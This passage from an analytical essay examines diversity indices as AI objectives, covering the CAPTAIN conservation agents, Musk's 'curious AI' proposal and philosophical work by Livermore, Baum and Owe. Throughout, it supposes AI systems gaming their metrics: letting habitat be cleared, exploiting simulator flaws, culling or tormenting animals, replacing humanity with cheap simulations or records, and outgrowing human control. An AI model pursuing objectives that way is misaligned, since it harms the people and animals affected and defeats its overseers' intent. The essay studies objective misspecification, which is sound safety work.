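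The preprint reports no experiments. Silvestro and colleagues suggest using language models to play the parts of local people while they adjust the software, but insist that this can never replace consulting real communities. Animals can't take part in the consultation, so the birds' suffering would affect the plan only if a person raised it.

### An agent that can only designate land

CAPTAIN's agents can only designate areas for protection or restoration. They can't shoot finches, put kiwis in a freezer, breed finches with intermediate beaks or persuade a taxonomist to split a species. These limits block most of the easy ways to raise a diversity index.

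A reward that counts surviving species is just as high when each has only a few members, but the agent has no way to reduce their populations. To save the kiwis it has to protect their forest, which also benefits the owls, the beetles and whatever else lives there, whether or not the reward counts them. This limit on the agent's actions is a safeguard that doesn't depend on choosing the right index.

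Limiting an agent's powers doesn't correct a bad target, though. The agent trained on area had the same limited powers as the one trained on species, but it spent its budget on land that did little for species.

An agent with limited powers can also raise an index by leaving places unprotected. Suppose its target is the inverse Simpson index, and loggers are about to clear a wood, which would reduce the island's grey finches from 700 to 350. Leaving the wood unprotected would raise the index from 1.86 to 2.48, and the agent's score with it. The agent could not carry out the cull that raises the index to 4, but its reward would increase whenever somebody else carried out part of it. Nobody has trained CAPTAIN on this index, and a designer who did should not expect the limit on its actions to prevent such neglect.

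People also decide whether to act on the agent's plans. Quintero Ossa and colleagues say that tools like CAPTAIN should inform human decisions, not carry them out, and Silvestro likewise holds that conservation must remain in human hands. Officials would probably reject an absurd plan, but they would find it harder to notice that a sensible-looking plan had left out a valley that should be protected, particularly if they relied on the agent because there were too many species for them to consider.

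None of these studies describes a test of whether the agent exploits faults in its simulator. Quintero Ossa and colleagues varied the pattern and severity of disturbance, but each agent ended with the same number of species in each risk category in all ten trials. They concluded that the disturbance was too mild to create a real worst case. The 250 simulations in the original study differed in species, climate and disturbance, but all followed the same rules, so an agent that had learned to exploit a faulty rule would have done well in every one.

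The simulator assumes that protection always works, which could mislead an agent. Disturbance drops as soon as the agent protects a block and never returns, whereas governments sometimes announce protected areas without enforcing them. The agent might therefore favour heavily threatened land, where protection achieves most in the simulation but may be hardest to enforce in practice. Researchers could check this by training the agent in the existing simulator and testing it in another where protection sometimes fails. If its advantage over Marxan disappeared there, that advantage would have depended on the assumption that protection always works.

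## Musk's proposal that a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting

CAPTAIN's agents can only choose land, but Elon Musk has proposed an objective for an AI that has no such limits and is far more intelligent than any person. He thinks the AI should try to understand the universe, and that it would then keep humans because they are interesting.

In an early version of the proposal, from April 2023, Musk said that a curious AI was unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). That July he launched an AI company, xAI. He said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He also said that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting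 than people. According to NBC San Diego, he preferred this approach to programming morality explicitly, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

Musk gives a more detailed argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Elon Musk*. He argues that an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so he expects it to want more intelligence, of more types, that lasts longer. He calls the amount "scale" and the variety "scope". He also expects it to want to see where humanity goes, because he thinks a future with people is more interesting than one with only rocks.

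When Patel asked why the AI would not find robots more interesting, Musk replied that many copies of the same robot add little. He said that eliminating humanity would free resources for only a few more robots, and the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity". He described his argument as a matter of probability and the goal as the best he could think of.

### A claim about disparity

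Musk gives no formula for how interesting something is. He came closest at the launch of xAI, when he said that an AI should minimise the error between what it thinks is true and what is true (Readwise's transcript). This measures accuracy, which an AI can improve by making the world simpler. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that destroys the solar system because it can be certain of every fact about an empty one. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that it is easiest to predict where humanity will go if it goes nowhere.

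Musk's examples can also be read as pointing to a different measure, disparity, in which a thing's contribution is its distance from its nearest neighbour in the rest of the collection, as in Weitzman's function. Another planet or another identical robot closely resembles things the AI already has, and humanity does not. Suppose that distance is 0 for another identical robot, 1 for another rocky planet and 100 for humanity. Losing humanity then lowers the collection's diversity by 100, and no number of identical robots can make up for it, because each adds 0.

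But Musk wants scale as well as scope, so the AI has to trade one against the other. In the interview he imagines a million times more silicon intelligence than biological. Suppose that identical robots supply 1,000,000 units of intelligence and humans supply 1, and that the resources humans use could instead run robots that supply 10 more units. Let the AI's score be the total amount of intelligence multiplied by a Hill number, with robots and humans counted as two completely different kinds.

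| Order q | Score with humans | Score with humans replaced by robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000,002 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 1,000,016 | 1,000,010 |
| 2 | 1,000,003 | 1,000,010 |

At order 2 the AI replaces everyone. The gain in robots is minuscule, as Musk says, but humans are such a small share of the total that the loss of diversity is even smaller. At order 1 the outcome depends on how many robots could run on the resources people use. With these figures the AI would even want more people, but if those resources could run 16 units of robots rather than 10, it would do best to keep only about three people in ten.

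At order 0, keeping humans doubles the score, which is the result Musk wants. But keeping a single human would also double it. Reducing humanity to one person would free almost all of its resources for robots and raise the score to nearly 2,000,020.

### Everything the AI could make instead

These figures assume that every robot is the same. Patel objected that the AI could make a million varieties of robot, and that whatever it could turn people into might be more interesting than people. Mowshowitz argues more generally that it is not enough for humans to be more interesting than rocks, because a maximiser compares humans with every potential alternative.

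An AI with limited matter and energy would compare what each kind adds to diversity with what it costs. It has a reason to keep humanity only if

v_h / c_h ≥ v_a / c_a

Here v_h is what humanity adds, c_h is the resources it uses, and v_a and c_a are the same quantities for the best alternative that the AI has not yet made. Suppose humanity adds 100 and uses 50 units of resources, while each new kind of robot adds 20 and uses 1 unit. Humanity is five times as distinctive as any one of these kinds of robot, but the same resources could support 50 new kinds, which together add 1,000.

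Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, make this point about an AI that pursues truth instead of variety. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient use of resources for finding truths. Their *Resources for Chapter 5* extends the argument to almost any problem an AI might want to solve.

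Musk's point that humanity uses few resources doesn't answer this objection, because the AI would still have a reason to replace humans with anything that added more diversity for the same resources. Humanity's low resource use does help if the AI eventually runs short of new things to make. Each new robot may be more similar to the existing ones than the last was, as happened with the finches whose beaks became ever more similar. Once the best remaining design adds less diversity per unit of resources than humanity does, the AI has a reason to keep humans. Depending on how the AI measures the difference between two minds, this could happen early or never, and the AI might eliminate humanity long before then.

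### What the AI might do with the people it kept

Even if humans are interesting enough to keep, it doesn't follow that the AI would keep many of them, or that they would be free or happy. Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe too, and have not spread chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees. When asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, he said he would tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, not to forget to expand human consciousness. The AI would not need this extra instruction if curiosity alone were sure to make it do so.

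Shin compares the proposal to a 1967 short story in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures forever. A diversity index that requires only a few members of each kind would be as high in that world as in one with eight billion contented people.

Curiosity could give the AI a reason to make people suffer. Alexander gives the example of scientists who study fruit flies, whose curiosity rarely benefits the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the rest suffer as a control group. Which human traits it studied would depend on what it found complex. If fingerprints were harder to predict than food culture, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

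A curious AI would also gain less from humans as it learned more about them, and could eventually lose interest. Alexander recalls that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy rats, learned what happened, and gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. A diversity index would protect people better in this respect. The kiwi adds 100 million years to the island's phylogenetic diversity however thoroughly biologists have studied it.

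Musk suggests that if reality is a simulation, whoever runs it will end it if it becomes boring, because people stop spending effort on boring simulations of their own. By the same reasoning, humans would be safe with a curious AI only while they remained interesting to it.

The AI might also prefer minds other than human ones. Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people, and suspects that after a thousand years of studying humans, the AI would start to find the lizard-people more interesting. A diversity index would reward keeping both, unless the AI needed the humans' resources to make the lizard-people.

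His most mathematical objection is that if complexity means information content, random noise is more complex than humans. One standard measure of the information in a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits have no pattern, so the program has to contain nearly all of them. A book of the same length has repeated words and familiar grammar, so a shorter program can print it. An AI that maximised this measure would replace the book with random noise, which also gets nearly the highest possible Vendi Score under some similarity functions.

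Other definitions of complexity give noise a low score, for instance by measuring how long the shortest program takes to run. Alexander guesses that most formal definitions of curiosity have some extreme case that people would find very boring. He offers no proof, but several of the diversity indices reach their maximum in such cases.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could train an AI to be curious in the intended way. Developers could reward it for uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons, but an AI that was curious only about things that already existed would earn the same rewards. That AI might later ban people from having children because new people would complicate its study of the existing ones.

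Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it care about truth. They cite Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This shows that an instruction can go badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence about curiosity, because Grok had an instruction about what to say and no goal of exploring the universe.

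### The best case for the proposal

Musk's strongest point is that destroying humanity would destroy information. An AI can always build another robot, but it could recover a lost species only from whatever records it had made. It also can't know which questions it will later want to ask, and keeping humans would preserve the chance to answer them. Faith made a similar argument for protecting species whose useful features nobody has yet discovered.

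This defence also gives the AI some reason to leave humans free. If it wants to know how humanity would develop by itself, interfering would make the evidence less useful, and experimenting on everyone would leave no untouched population to observe.

Curiosity about undisturbed humans would give an AI only a limited reason for restraint. The undisturbed population could be small, and the AI could experiment on everyone else. Leaving people alone would also mean not helping them. An AI that wanted to see how an isolated society coped with an epidemic would have a reason to withhold the cure. Alexander observes that curiosity gives the AI no reason to provide the age of plenty Musk hopes for.

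Musk also says that trying to give an AI this goal is better than not trying, and an AI that found people interesting would probably be less dangerous than one with no interest in them. Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI built only to be curious would have no reason to obey.

Musk answers that people will not stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. If he is right, Alexander's safeguard would eventually fail. But nobody could then correct a mistake in the AI's idea of what is interesting, so the goal would have to be right from the start. Mowshowitz quotes another response, from Rob Bensinger, who says that people can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

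### When a simulated being counts as a new kind

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they are inconvenient, and run mostly crude simulations of them. Whether this lowers diversity depends on what makes a simulated being count as a member of a kind. A designer could decide this by the being's behaviour, its information content, or whether it has experiences.

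If kinds are defined by behaviour, a being that acts differently from the others counts as a new kind. Alexander mentions the citizens in SimCity, a city-building game, who are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic. Suppose a program gives each citizen 20 habits, each either on or off. That makes 1,048,576 combinations. The citizens don't need food, and each takes 20 bits to describe, so an AI could list them all in about 2.6 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph.

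A similarity-sensitive index reduces this total because many of the citizens are nearly alike, but it doesn't remove the incentive. If the similarity between two citizens is e^(−d), where d is the number of habits on which they differ, a population with equal numbers of every combination has a diversity of about 1,990. Humans and identical robots have a diversity of 2, even if they are equally numerous and have nothing in common. Each additional habit raises the citizens' diversity by 46 per cent and requires only one more switch in the program.

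One might reply that simulating humans takes a lot of power. At the launch of xAI, Musk compared a good novelist, who uses about 10 watts for higher thought, with a 10-megawatt data centre that still could not write a better novel. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but a faithful simulation of a whole person might still need more power than the person does. An AI that needed exact copies of humans might therefore use less power by keeping the originals.

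An AI that maximises variety doesn't need exact copies, however. It can choose the kinds that take the least computation, and these can be very simple if the measure of behaviour is coarse. Even if the AI aims to learn about humanity, it can simulate thousands of histories with different starting conditions, whereas living people provide only one. It would need some real people to check that its simulations were accurate, but that is a better reason to keep a small sample than to keep everyone.

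If the AI values humans only for their information content, it may not even need to simulate them, because it could store records instead. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes at two bits each. A detailed brain scan would take far more space, but it would not need food or land. The AI could then address Musk's worry about losing the information associated with humanity by making good records before killing everyone. It could also add new kinds of data by generating random files, since a long random file almost certainly differs from every existing file.

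Both tests allow the AI to leave out whatever makes a living being resource-intensive to keep. A computer can produce or store behaviour and information without a body, a habitat or a life worth living. Simulated variety would therefore take the fewest resources to produce under an index based on either, and a rule that the index must stay above a minimum would permit replacing everyone with programs.

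Musk sometimes seems to have the stricter test in mind. He tells Patel that he wants the AI to maximise the types of consciousness as well as the amount. If only beings with experiences count, stored scans don't, and neither do SimCity's citizens if they feel nothing. This would protect living people much better, at least if conscious programs were impossible or took enormous resources to run. If they took few resources, the AI could still replace people with them, and some of the programs might be miserable, since a new type of misery is also a new type of experience.

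The designer would also have to tell the AI how to recognise experience, and nobody has a reliable test for it in a program. A test based on what the program does, or on how it processes information, would let the AI look for the program that passed using the fewest resources, whether or not that program felt anything.

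## Diversity of experience: can an index count what matters to the beings?

Even an index that counted only beings with experiences would not necessarily rise when those beings' lives went better. A designer who wanted it to would have to decide what to do about welfare, meaning how well or badly a life goes for whoever lives it. She can leave welfare out of the similarities between beings, or she can include it. Both choices lead to trouble. (The dilemma is original to this reference, though several philosophers have dealt with parts of it.)

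If the index leaves out welfare, it stays the same no matter how good or bad the beings' lives become.

If a diversity index includes welfare among the traits it compares, it counts a mix of misery and happiness as variety. Suppose a group of animals are alike in everything but welfare, and that a contented animal and one in agony have a similarity of 0. If all of them are contented, the effective number is 1. If half are in agony, it is 2. If all are in agony, it is 1 again. The index therefore ranks universal agony equal to universal contentment, and the mixture above both. A higher similarity reduces the mixed group's advantage, but at 0.5 the group still scores 1.33.

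On the island, order-2 diversity with the similarities based on split times was 1.17. Suppose that a contented bird and one in agony have a similarity of 0, whatever their kinds. The AI could then raise the index to 2.34 by putting half the birds of each kind in agony, which is close to the 2.46 it could reach by changing the proportions of the four kinds. An instruction to keep the index from falling would also be dangerous. If all the kiwis died, the AI could restore the index by shooting 143 grey finches or by putting ten grey finches in agony.

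Similarity is symmetric. Joy is as far from agony as agony is from joy, so the index would stay the same if every contented animal swapped places with one in agony. Information about which lives are good has to come from outside the similarities, as in Weitzman's formula, which has a separate term for value other than diversity.

### Varied experience as a value alongside well-being

In *Valuing Diversity*, the legal scholar Michael Livermore (2024) proposes a theory with this sort of separation, called heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". In this theory, the value of a world depends on its inhabitants' total well-being, how fairly that well-being is distributed, and how varied their experiences are. Species and ecosystems have no value of their own. Livermore therefore sees no moral difference between a beautiful planet and an ugly one if nobody will ever live on either.

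His main argument is a thought experiment called Copied Colonies. A society plans to settle other solar systems with ships that carry frozen embryos. When a ship arrives, robots will raise the children, who will found a colony of about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos into many sets of twins, so every colony starts with the same people. Under the Unique Plan, every colony starts with different people, but the society cannot build as many ships.

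Livermore removes the practical reasons to prefer the Unique Plan. Varied colonies might be more likely to survive an unexpected danger, but he stipulates that the Identical Plan still produces more people and more total well-being. Colonists might think less of their own projects if they knew that many near-copies of themselves were pursuing the same ones, so he stipulates that they don't mind. If the Identical Plan still seems worse in some way, Livermore thinks this is because its people live such similar lives.

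The case is well designed, but its stipulations are hard for readers to keep to. It is difficult to imagine a million people repeated on a thousand ships without thinking that one disaster could kill them all. Someone who prefers the Unique Plan may be responding to that danger despite the stipulations, and nobody can easily check whether they are.

A critic could also accept that every colonist matters but deny that variety among them does. *Theories of Biodiversity Value* makes this objection about animals. An animal's consciousness or needs may give people a reason to care about that animal, but not obviously a reason to care about having many sorts of consciousness. The Conversation's *Is an ethic of biodiversity enough?* argues, conversely, that people have no reason to conserve species unless they already value living things. Livermore's theory meets this second requirement because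 it starts from individual beings and their experiences.

To answer the first objection, Livermore compares diversity with equality. Equality isn't a feature of anyone's experience either, yet many people think a fair distribution of well-being makes a world better. The comparison shows that a theory can start from individuals and still give weight to a pattern among them. But inequality usually gives the person who has less a complaint, while a colonist with a thousand happy twins on other ships has nothing to complain about. Livermore himself finds it unclear why people who didn't yet know what lives they would have should want to insure against having rare experiences, as they might against being poor.

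The theory doesn't always support conservation. It gives a reason to save a species only to the extent that its members experience the world in an unusual way, and no reason to save a plant that has no experiences and doesn't affect anyone else's. It implies that the disappearance of the Neanderthals was a serious loss, because they probably experienced the world differently from modern humans. It also supports creating new forms of experience, through synthetic biology or conscious AI if that is possible, although Livermore adds that the risks may outweigh this benefit.

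### Counting lives or counting moments

Livermore suggests measuring variety of experience with Weitzman's diversity function, which needs only the distances between pairs. Some comparisons are easy. Two horses presumably have more similar experiences than a horse and a cat do, and a horse and an octopus differ even more. But someone also has to decide whether to compare single experiences or whole lives. Livermore shows that this choice matters by imagining two worlds in which three people each have three experiences of types X, Y and Z.

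| Person | Left World | Right World |
|---|---|---|
| Abe | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Betty | X, Y, Y | X, Y, Z |
| Caleb | X, Z, Z | X, Y, Z |

Each type of experience occurs three times in both worlds, so an index that compares moments gives the two worlds the same value. An index that compares lives gives Right World a diversity of 0, because its three lives are identical, and gives Left World a higher value.

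How much higher depends on the distance. Livermore suggests a symmetrised form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how much two distributions differ. In its usual form, this is infinite whenever one life contains an experience that the other lacks, as Betty's lacks Z. A designer could avoid this by assuming that every life contains a tiny amount of every experience, but the amount she chose would affect the distances.

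A simpler distance between two people is the proportion of one's moments that would have to change to match the other's. Abe is then 1/3 from Betty and 1/3 from Caleb, while Betty and Caleb are 2/3 apart. Livermore describes Weitzman's procedure as starting from a random member and repeatedly adding whichever remaining member is nearest to those already chosen. That procedure gives Left World a diversity of 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. Weitzman's actual recursion gives 2/3 + 1/3, or 1, because it can start with Betty and Caleb and then add Abe. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the distances are ultrametric, like the split times on the island's tree, and there is little reason to expect distances between experiences to be.

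The choice between lives and moments matters more than the choice of procedure. Suppose X is music, Y is friendship and Z is walking in the hills. An AI that maximised variety among lives would give all the music to Abe, all the friendship to Betty and all the walking to Caleb. Their lives would have nothing in common, and both methods would give a diversity of 2. This would add no experience to the world, and each person would lose two of the three.

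Livermore acknowledges that Right World seems better for each individual if a rich life is better than a monotonous one. To isolate diversity, he assumes that Caleb's second Z is worth as much to him as his first. In practice, Caleb would probably get tired of walking, which would count against the AI's plan under the theory's well-being term. Livermore still prefers to compare lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins. An index that compared moments would not reward the AI for specialising people in this way, but it would also not penalise Right World, where everybody lives the same life.

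He notes that Abe, Betty and Caleb could just as well be three towns. An AI that maximised variety among towns would have a reason to sort people by their way of life, much as it separated the finches from the owls when its target was the difference between islands.

### Why suffering doesn't count as variety

If every experience counted towards diversity, the theory could rank a world in which someone suffers in unusual ways above one in which the same person has a good but common life. Livermore rejects any theory with that result. In the version he finds most plausible, only positive experiences add to diversity, and rare suffering makes a world worse by the same amount as common suffering.

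Leaving animals in agony out of the diversity count is a good answer to the dilemma. If half of a group of otherwise identical animals are in agony, only the contented half count, so the group's diversity is 1 instead of 2. The agony also lowers total well-being, so an AI whose objective includes both diversity and well-being would gain nothing by hurting the animals.

The answer depends heavily on the AI correctly placing the boundary between positive and negative experience. Livermore doesn't say that a strange experience must be very good to count fully towards diversity. If it need only be slightly better than nothing, an AI that mistook mild misery for mild contentment could get full credit for adding a new type of experience. Weighting each experience's contribution to diversity by how good it is would give some protection, because experiences near the boundary would add almost nothing.

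Baum and Owe are less sure that the variety of suffering makes no difference. They imagine three people in excruciating pain whom nobody can help, and ask whether it would be better for them to have the same type of pain or different types. They struggle to answer but tentatively favour the same type, perhaps because it is bad for each type of pain to exist at all.

Livermore rejects the view that varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering, because it might make ten people with the same pain preferable to nine people with nine different pains. That would mean accepting an extra victim for the sake of uniformity. A critic could object that it is arbitrary for variety to matter among pleasures but not among pains. Livermore replies that well-being and suffering are very different, and that treating them alike needs as much justification as treating them differently.

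### What diversity can cost a person

Excluding suffering still leaves people exposed to smaller harms. Suppose two people have identical lives, each with a well-being of 10. In a second world, one of them still has 10, but the other has a different life with a well-being of 7, and the theory adds 5 for the diversity. The first world scores 20 and the second scores 22, so the theory ranks the second higher, although one person is worse off there and nobody is better off. With these figures, the second world would rank higher as long as the different life had a well-being above 5.

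This conflicts with the Pareto principle, according to which a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. Livermore accepts the conflict because, he argues, if diversity could never outweigh such a change, it could only break ties. He keeps a weaker principle that applies when two worlds are equally diverse. He also points out that egalitarians face a similar objection, because greater equality can come from making the better-off worse off without helping anybody.

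An AI that followed this theory would sometimes have a reason to prevent people from improving their lives. Suppose the person with 7 is a herder who would be happier in the city, where her life would be much like the other person's. The AI would score higher if she stayed put. The total includes her loss of 3, but the theory doesn't require anyone to ask her whether the world's variety is worth that much to her.

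In Livermore's case of the Lifesaving Medicine, there is enough medicine to save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Diversity gives a reason to save the small group. Livermore allows that equal respect for persons may override this reason, and he thinks diversity has a stronger claim in decisions about who will be born, such as how to allocate a scarce fertility treatment. A weighted sum of well-being and diversity contains no rule for when equal respect overrides diversity, so an AI would need some other way to tell.

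Diversity could also give the AI a reason to leave animals to suffer. Livermore imagines a programme that controls prey numbers with contraceptives and gives predators vegetarian food and toys to hunt. Even if this programme reduced suffering at a lower cost than farm reforms would, Livermore argues, diversity could justify choosing the reforms instead, because the programme might partly domesticate the wild animals and make their experiences less varied. A hare's terror adds nothing to diversity, but the theory could still allow foxes to go on hunting hares in order to preserve wild animals' other experiences.

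In population ethics, judging by total well-being makes a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Livermore suspects that it seems repugnant partly because we imagine the huge population as a swarm of people who are all alike. If each of them were as much an individual as anybody in the smaller population, he thinks, preferring the larger one might not seem so repugnant.

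That may explain some people's reactions, but counting diversity also creates a new version of the problem. Livermore describes a world in which everyone's life is extraordinarily varied but barely worth living, and his theory could rank it above a smaller world of excellent lives. He suggests that extra variety might have diminishing value or that a minimum of diversity might be required, but leaves the details open.

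### A capsule that survives the universe

Livermore's theory assumes that varied experience is worth having for its own sake. Baum and Owe ask whether diversity of any kind is valuable for its own sake, including diversity among objects that have no experiences. They use a test from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who proposed judging a thing's value in itself by imagining that it existed completely alone.

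In their version, the universe is about to be destroyed, and humanity can send out one capsule that will survive. At first, the only things available are cups, balls and shoes. Baum and Owe would rather send one of each than three of the same, even though nobody will ever see them. This preference could come from the objects' connection with human civilisation, so they replace the objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit". People know only that these three things are different from one another. Baum and Owe would still choose one of each, and they would prefer that result even if a random process filled the capsule. They conclude that at least some diversity is valuable in itself.

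Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, would probably disagree with Baum and Owe. He presents the view that diversity has value because people appreciate it, so in a world without people, natural diversity would have no more value than the treasures of the Louvre. On this view, Baum and Owe's judgement about the capsule reflects their own preference, because they were still the ones imagining it, even though they had removed people from its future and from the choice of its contents. Livermore's theory also gives the capsule no value, because nothing inside it has experiences.

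An AI that accepted Baum and Owe's conclusion about the capsule could earn some credit for varied objects in a universe with nobody left alive. Under Heyd's or Livermore's view it would earn none, so it would have no reason to fill empty space with such objects. Both views would still need to specify whose appreciation or which experiences count.

The capsule thought experiment also shows little about how much diversity is worth. Everything else is equal by design, so diversity would decide the choice even if it had only the slightest value. Baum and Owe recognise this limit and use other thought experiments to compare diversity with other values.

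### More women in prison

Diversity can look absurd as a goal when other things are not equal. Bouville (2007), in *Is diversity good?*, points out that if most people are clever and healthy, someone who cared only about diversity would have to promote stupidity and sickness. They would also want to imprison more women, because women are under-represented in prison.

The prison example works with an ordinary diversity index. If a prison holds 95 men and 5 women, the inverse Simpson index for the sexes is 1.10. Jailing another 90 women or releasing 90 of the men would raise it to 2. The index does not depend on whether any of these people committed a crime.

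Baum and Owe think the prison example shows only that other considerations can outweigh diversity, which they accept. They go further on the case of sickness and stupidity, arguing that people who value diversity usually have in mind different types of things, not different amounts of one thing such as health. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar raised a similar case about wealth, observing that a rich population would become more diverse if some of its members were poor. Baum and Owe respond that if a rich family and a poor family are equally happy, this isn't obviously worse than having two rich families.

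The distinction between types and amounts weakens the argument about wealth, but it doesn't remove the problem of sickness. Malaria and gout are different types of illness, so a population with both has more types of illness than a healthy one. Baum and Owe admit that the line between type and amount can be blurry, and that the diversity of bad things is a separate difficulty. The designer of an index also has to draw that line herself. If she includes health among the traits that determine similarity, a difference in health makes two people less similar, whether she calls it a difference in type or in amount.

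Bouville also questions which differences should count. Most people who discuss diversity seem to treat skin colour as more important than hair colour. They usually justify this by a history of discrimination, but he argues that if diversity is good in itself, its value can't depend on history. He also imagines a man and a woman who have led essentially the same life. The woman adds little diversity to a group that already includes the man, because many other men differ from him more than she does, so sex is at most a rough guide to whatever difference is supposed to be valuable.

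Heyd reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two supermarkets, one that sells more kinds of soup and one that sells more brands of fewer kinds. He holds that no one can measure which shop is more diverse until someone has decided what the variety is for. Diversity may still have value in itself, but a designer can't discover that value by calculating an index. She has to decide what is worth having before she can choose the similarities the index uses.

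Bouville concludes that diversity is at most one good among others. He suggests that it might serve only to break ties, and remarks that people could then ignore it.

### Losing one species or culture among many

Many people feel that the extinction of a single species is a grave loss. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that the value of diversity can't explain this feeling. As Baum and Owe summarise his argument, if diversity were all that mattered, losing a few species from a world with very many would be a small loss. Baum and Owe reply that this shows only that environmentalists must also value something else, perhaps the species themselves.

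There is also reason to doubt that the loss would be small. Losing one of a million equally distinct species can be serious even though it reduces their number by only a millionth, just as one person's death is serious in a world of eight billion people. Under Faith's index, losing the kiwis lowers the total by 100 million years whether the island has three other kinds of bird or three thousand, as long as none of them is more closely related to the kiwis than the finches and owls are. Sober's argument needs the further assumption that each species adds less value when there are more of them. This is plausible for near-duplicates, but not obvious for species that have little in common.

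Sober examined several of environmentalists' other explanations for the feeling. One is that each small loss brings the world closer to disaster. According to Karkathar in *The Value of Biodiversity*, Sober responded that this argument doesn't show how close disaster is. Another explanation is that an endangered species might have some undiscovered use. Sober objected that a rational decision can't come from ignorance. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, replies that the argument actually rests on probability, since people can judge that a species may well be useful without knowing how. According to Attfield, Sober himself bases environmentalism on the aesthetic value of nature.

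In 2002, the philosopher Neil Levy applied Sober's reasoning to cultures. As Baum and Owe describe it, he imagined an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the dominant culture, which might even benefit them. Yet when the whole minority culture disappears, something bad seems to have happened. Levy argued that in a world with many cultures, the loss of diversity is too small to explain why this seems bad. Baum and Owe find this plausible, but again reply that cultural diversity may be one value among several.

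Their reply is fair, but the argument is stronger if the lost culture is replaced. Suppose an AI ran everyone in a small Arctic community through the machine, then founded a new culture elsewhere that was just as different from all the others. A diversity index might not fall. If people regretted losing the Arctic culture because it reduced diversity, the new one should console them. It probably wouldn't, because they cared about that particular language, its songs, and the people who had handed them down. An AI told to keep cultural diversity from falling would be allowed to make this exchange.

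Under Livermore's theory, whether the machine should be used depends on what it does to people's lives. If the former minority gain a little well-being but a very unusual way of experiencing the world is lost, the theory could imply that the machine should stay switched off, even if every member of the minority had chosen to use it. But the theory would allow the replacement, provided the new culture's experiences were as varied and as good.

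### The box and the genie

Baum and Owe's box maximises the diversity of its contents and changes nothing else. To think about large amounts of diversity, they ask whether it would be good to put a rainforest or the whole human population inside.

Baum and Owe feel drawn to two answers, but tentatively side with more diversity. If diversity is good, more of it should be better. But a highly diverse world might also lose its unity, as a painting can when it has too many colours. The philosopher Katie McShane had raised this worry about a natural world full of things too different to form a coherent whole. Baum and Owe suspect that the worry comes partly from practical problems, which the box rules out by definition, and partly from the difficulty of imagining anything so complicated.

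Their language example suggests that the worry deserves more weight. They imagine that the box leaves everyone with one common language and gives each person a second language of their own, unrelated to all the others. This produces an enormous number of languages, but nobody could use their second one to talk to anyone else. Baum and Owe would not want maximum variety either. Given a hundred objects, they would choose about 80 to 90 kinds instead of 100, so that some kinds had more members than others and the collection had a more interesting pattern. If all the kinds were equally different from one another, no index described so far would give that collection its highest score.

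In their third thought experiment, a genie can rearrange the entire cosmos in whatever way is morally best. Someone who valued only well-being might ask the genie to find the arrangement of matter that produces the most well-being in a small space and repeat it everywhere. This would extend Livermore's Identical Plan to the whole cosmos. Baum and Owe ask how much well-being, or any other intrinsic value, they would give up to make the cosmos less repetitive.

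They disagree about how much weight diversity should get. The first would use it only to choose between arrangements that were otherwise equally good, while the second would sacrifice a little of the other values to get more of it. Both think diversity should not be a major factor when other intrinsic values are at stake. The evidence for this is the intuitions of two people, who call the finding tentative and expect others to disagree. Still, the low weight they gave diversity is notable because they had looked so carefully for its value and were confident that they had found it.

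Even a small weight on diversity could make a large difference, depending on the index. Suppose the cosmos has room for a million lives. The best possible life has a well-being of 10, every other design has 9, and no two designs have anything in common. Copying the best life everywhere gives a total of 10 million. If the genie replaces a thousand of the copies with a thousand different lives, the total falls by only a hundredth of one per cent, while the number of kinds rises from 1 to 1,001. Someone who counted kinds would see a large gain in diversity for a small loss of well-being. But the inverse Simpson index would rise only from 1 to 1.002, and the genie would have to replace half of all the lives to raise it to 4.

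A small weight on diversity also protects well-being only if the amount of diversity available is limited. In the example of the two people, reducing the diversity bonus from 5 to 1 would make the different lives worth 18 in total, so the theory would rank them below two lives at 10. But if the AI could keep finding new ways for the second life to differ, and the index rose without limit, the bonus would eventually exceed 3 and reverse that ranking.
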